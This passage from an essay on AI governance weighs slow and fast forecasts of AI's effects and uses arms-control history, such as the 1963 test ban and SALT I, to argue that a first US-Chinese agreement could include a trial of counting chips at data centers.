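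Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower transformation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that AI's effects will come more slowly, because people and organizations will take longer to change. On this view, governments would have more time to reform their institutions and prepare society for the risks, and a series of agreements would make more sense.

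Slow adoption of AI would not give every kind of agreement more time. An office may need years to reorganize its work around AI, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could use a new ability within days. Rules about employment or education could therefore develop gradually, while a rule meant to keep a dangerous model from spreading would have to be ready before anyone trained the model.

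Nobody can know yet which forecast is more accurate. A first agreement that is useful by itself makes sense under either one, but an agreement valued mainly for what might follow 20 years later depends on the slower forecast being right.

### When a first step delays the next one

A modest agreement can also reduce the political pressure for a stronger one. After the partial test ban of 1963, nuclear testing no longer spread much fallout, and public interest in a complete ban declined. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Still, the partial ban may not have prevented a complete one. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections for five years, so the likely alternative in 1963 was continued testing in the open air.

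Governments may also treat a minimum duty as all that anyone expects of them. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames the vagueness of the climate convention for slow cuts in emissions. And leaders sometimes win support for an agreement by agreeing to new weapons. In 1972 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support for SALT I conditional on funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber.

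These drawbacks are smaller when the first step includes some of the work that the next one will require. The Stockholm agreement limited no weapons, but it gave Soviet and Western officers practice in receiving inspectors. The US-Chinese channel has nothing similar so far. The two governments could add a trial in which experts from each country test a method of counting chips at one commercial data center in the other. The trial would not limit either country's AI, and it would help both sides find out whether inspectors could count the chips without learning too much.
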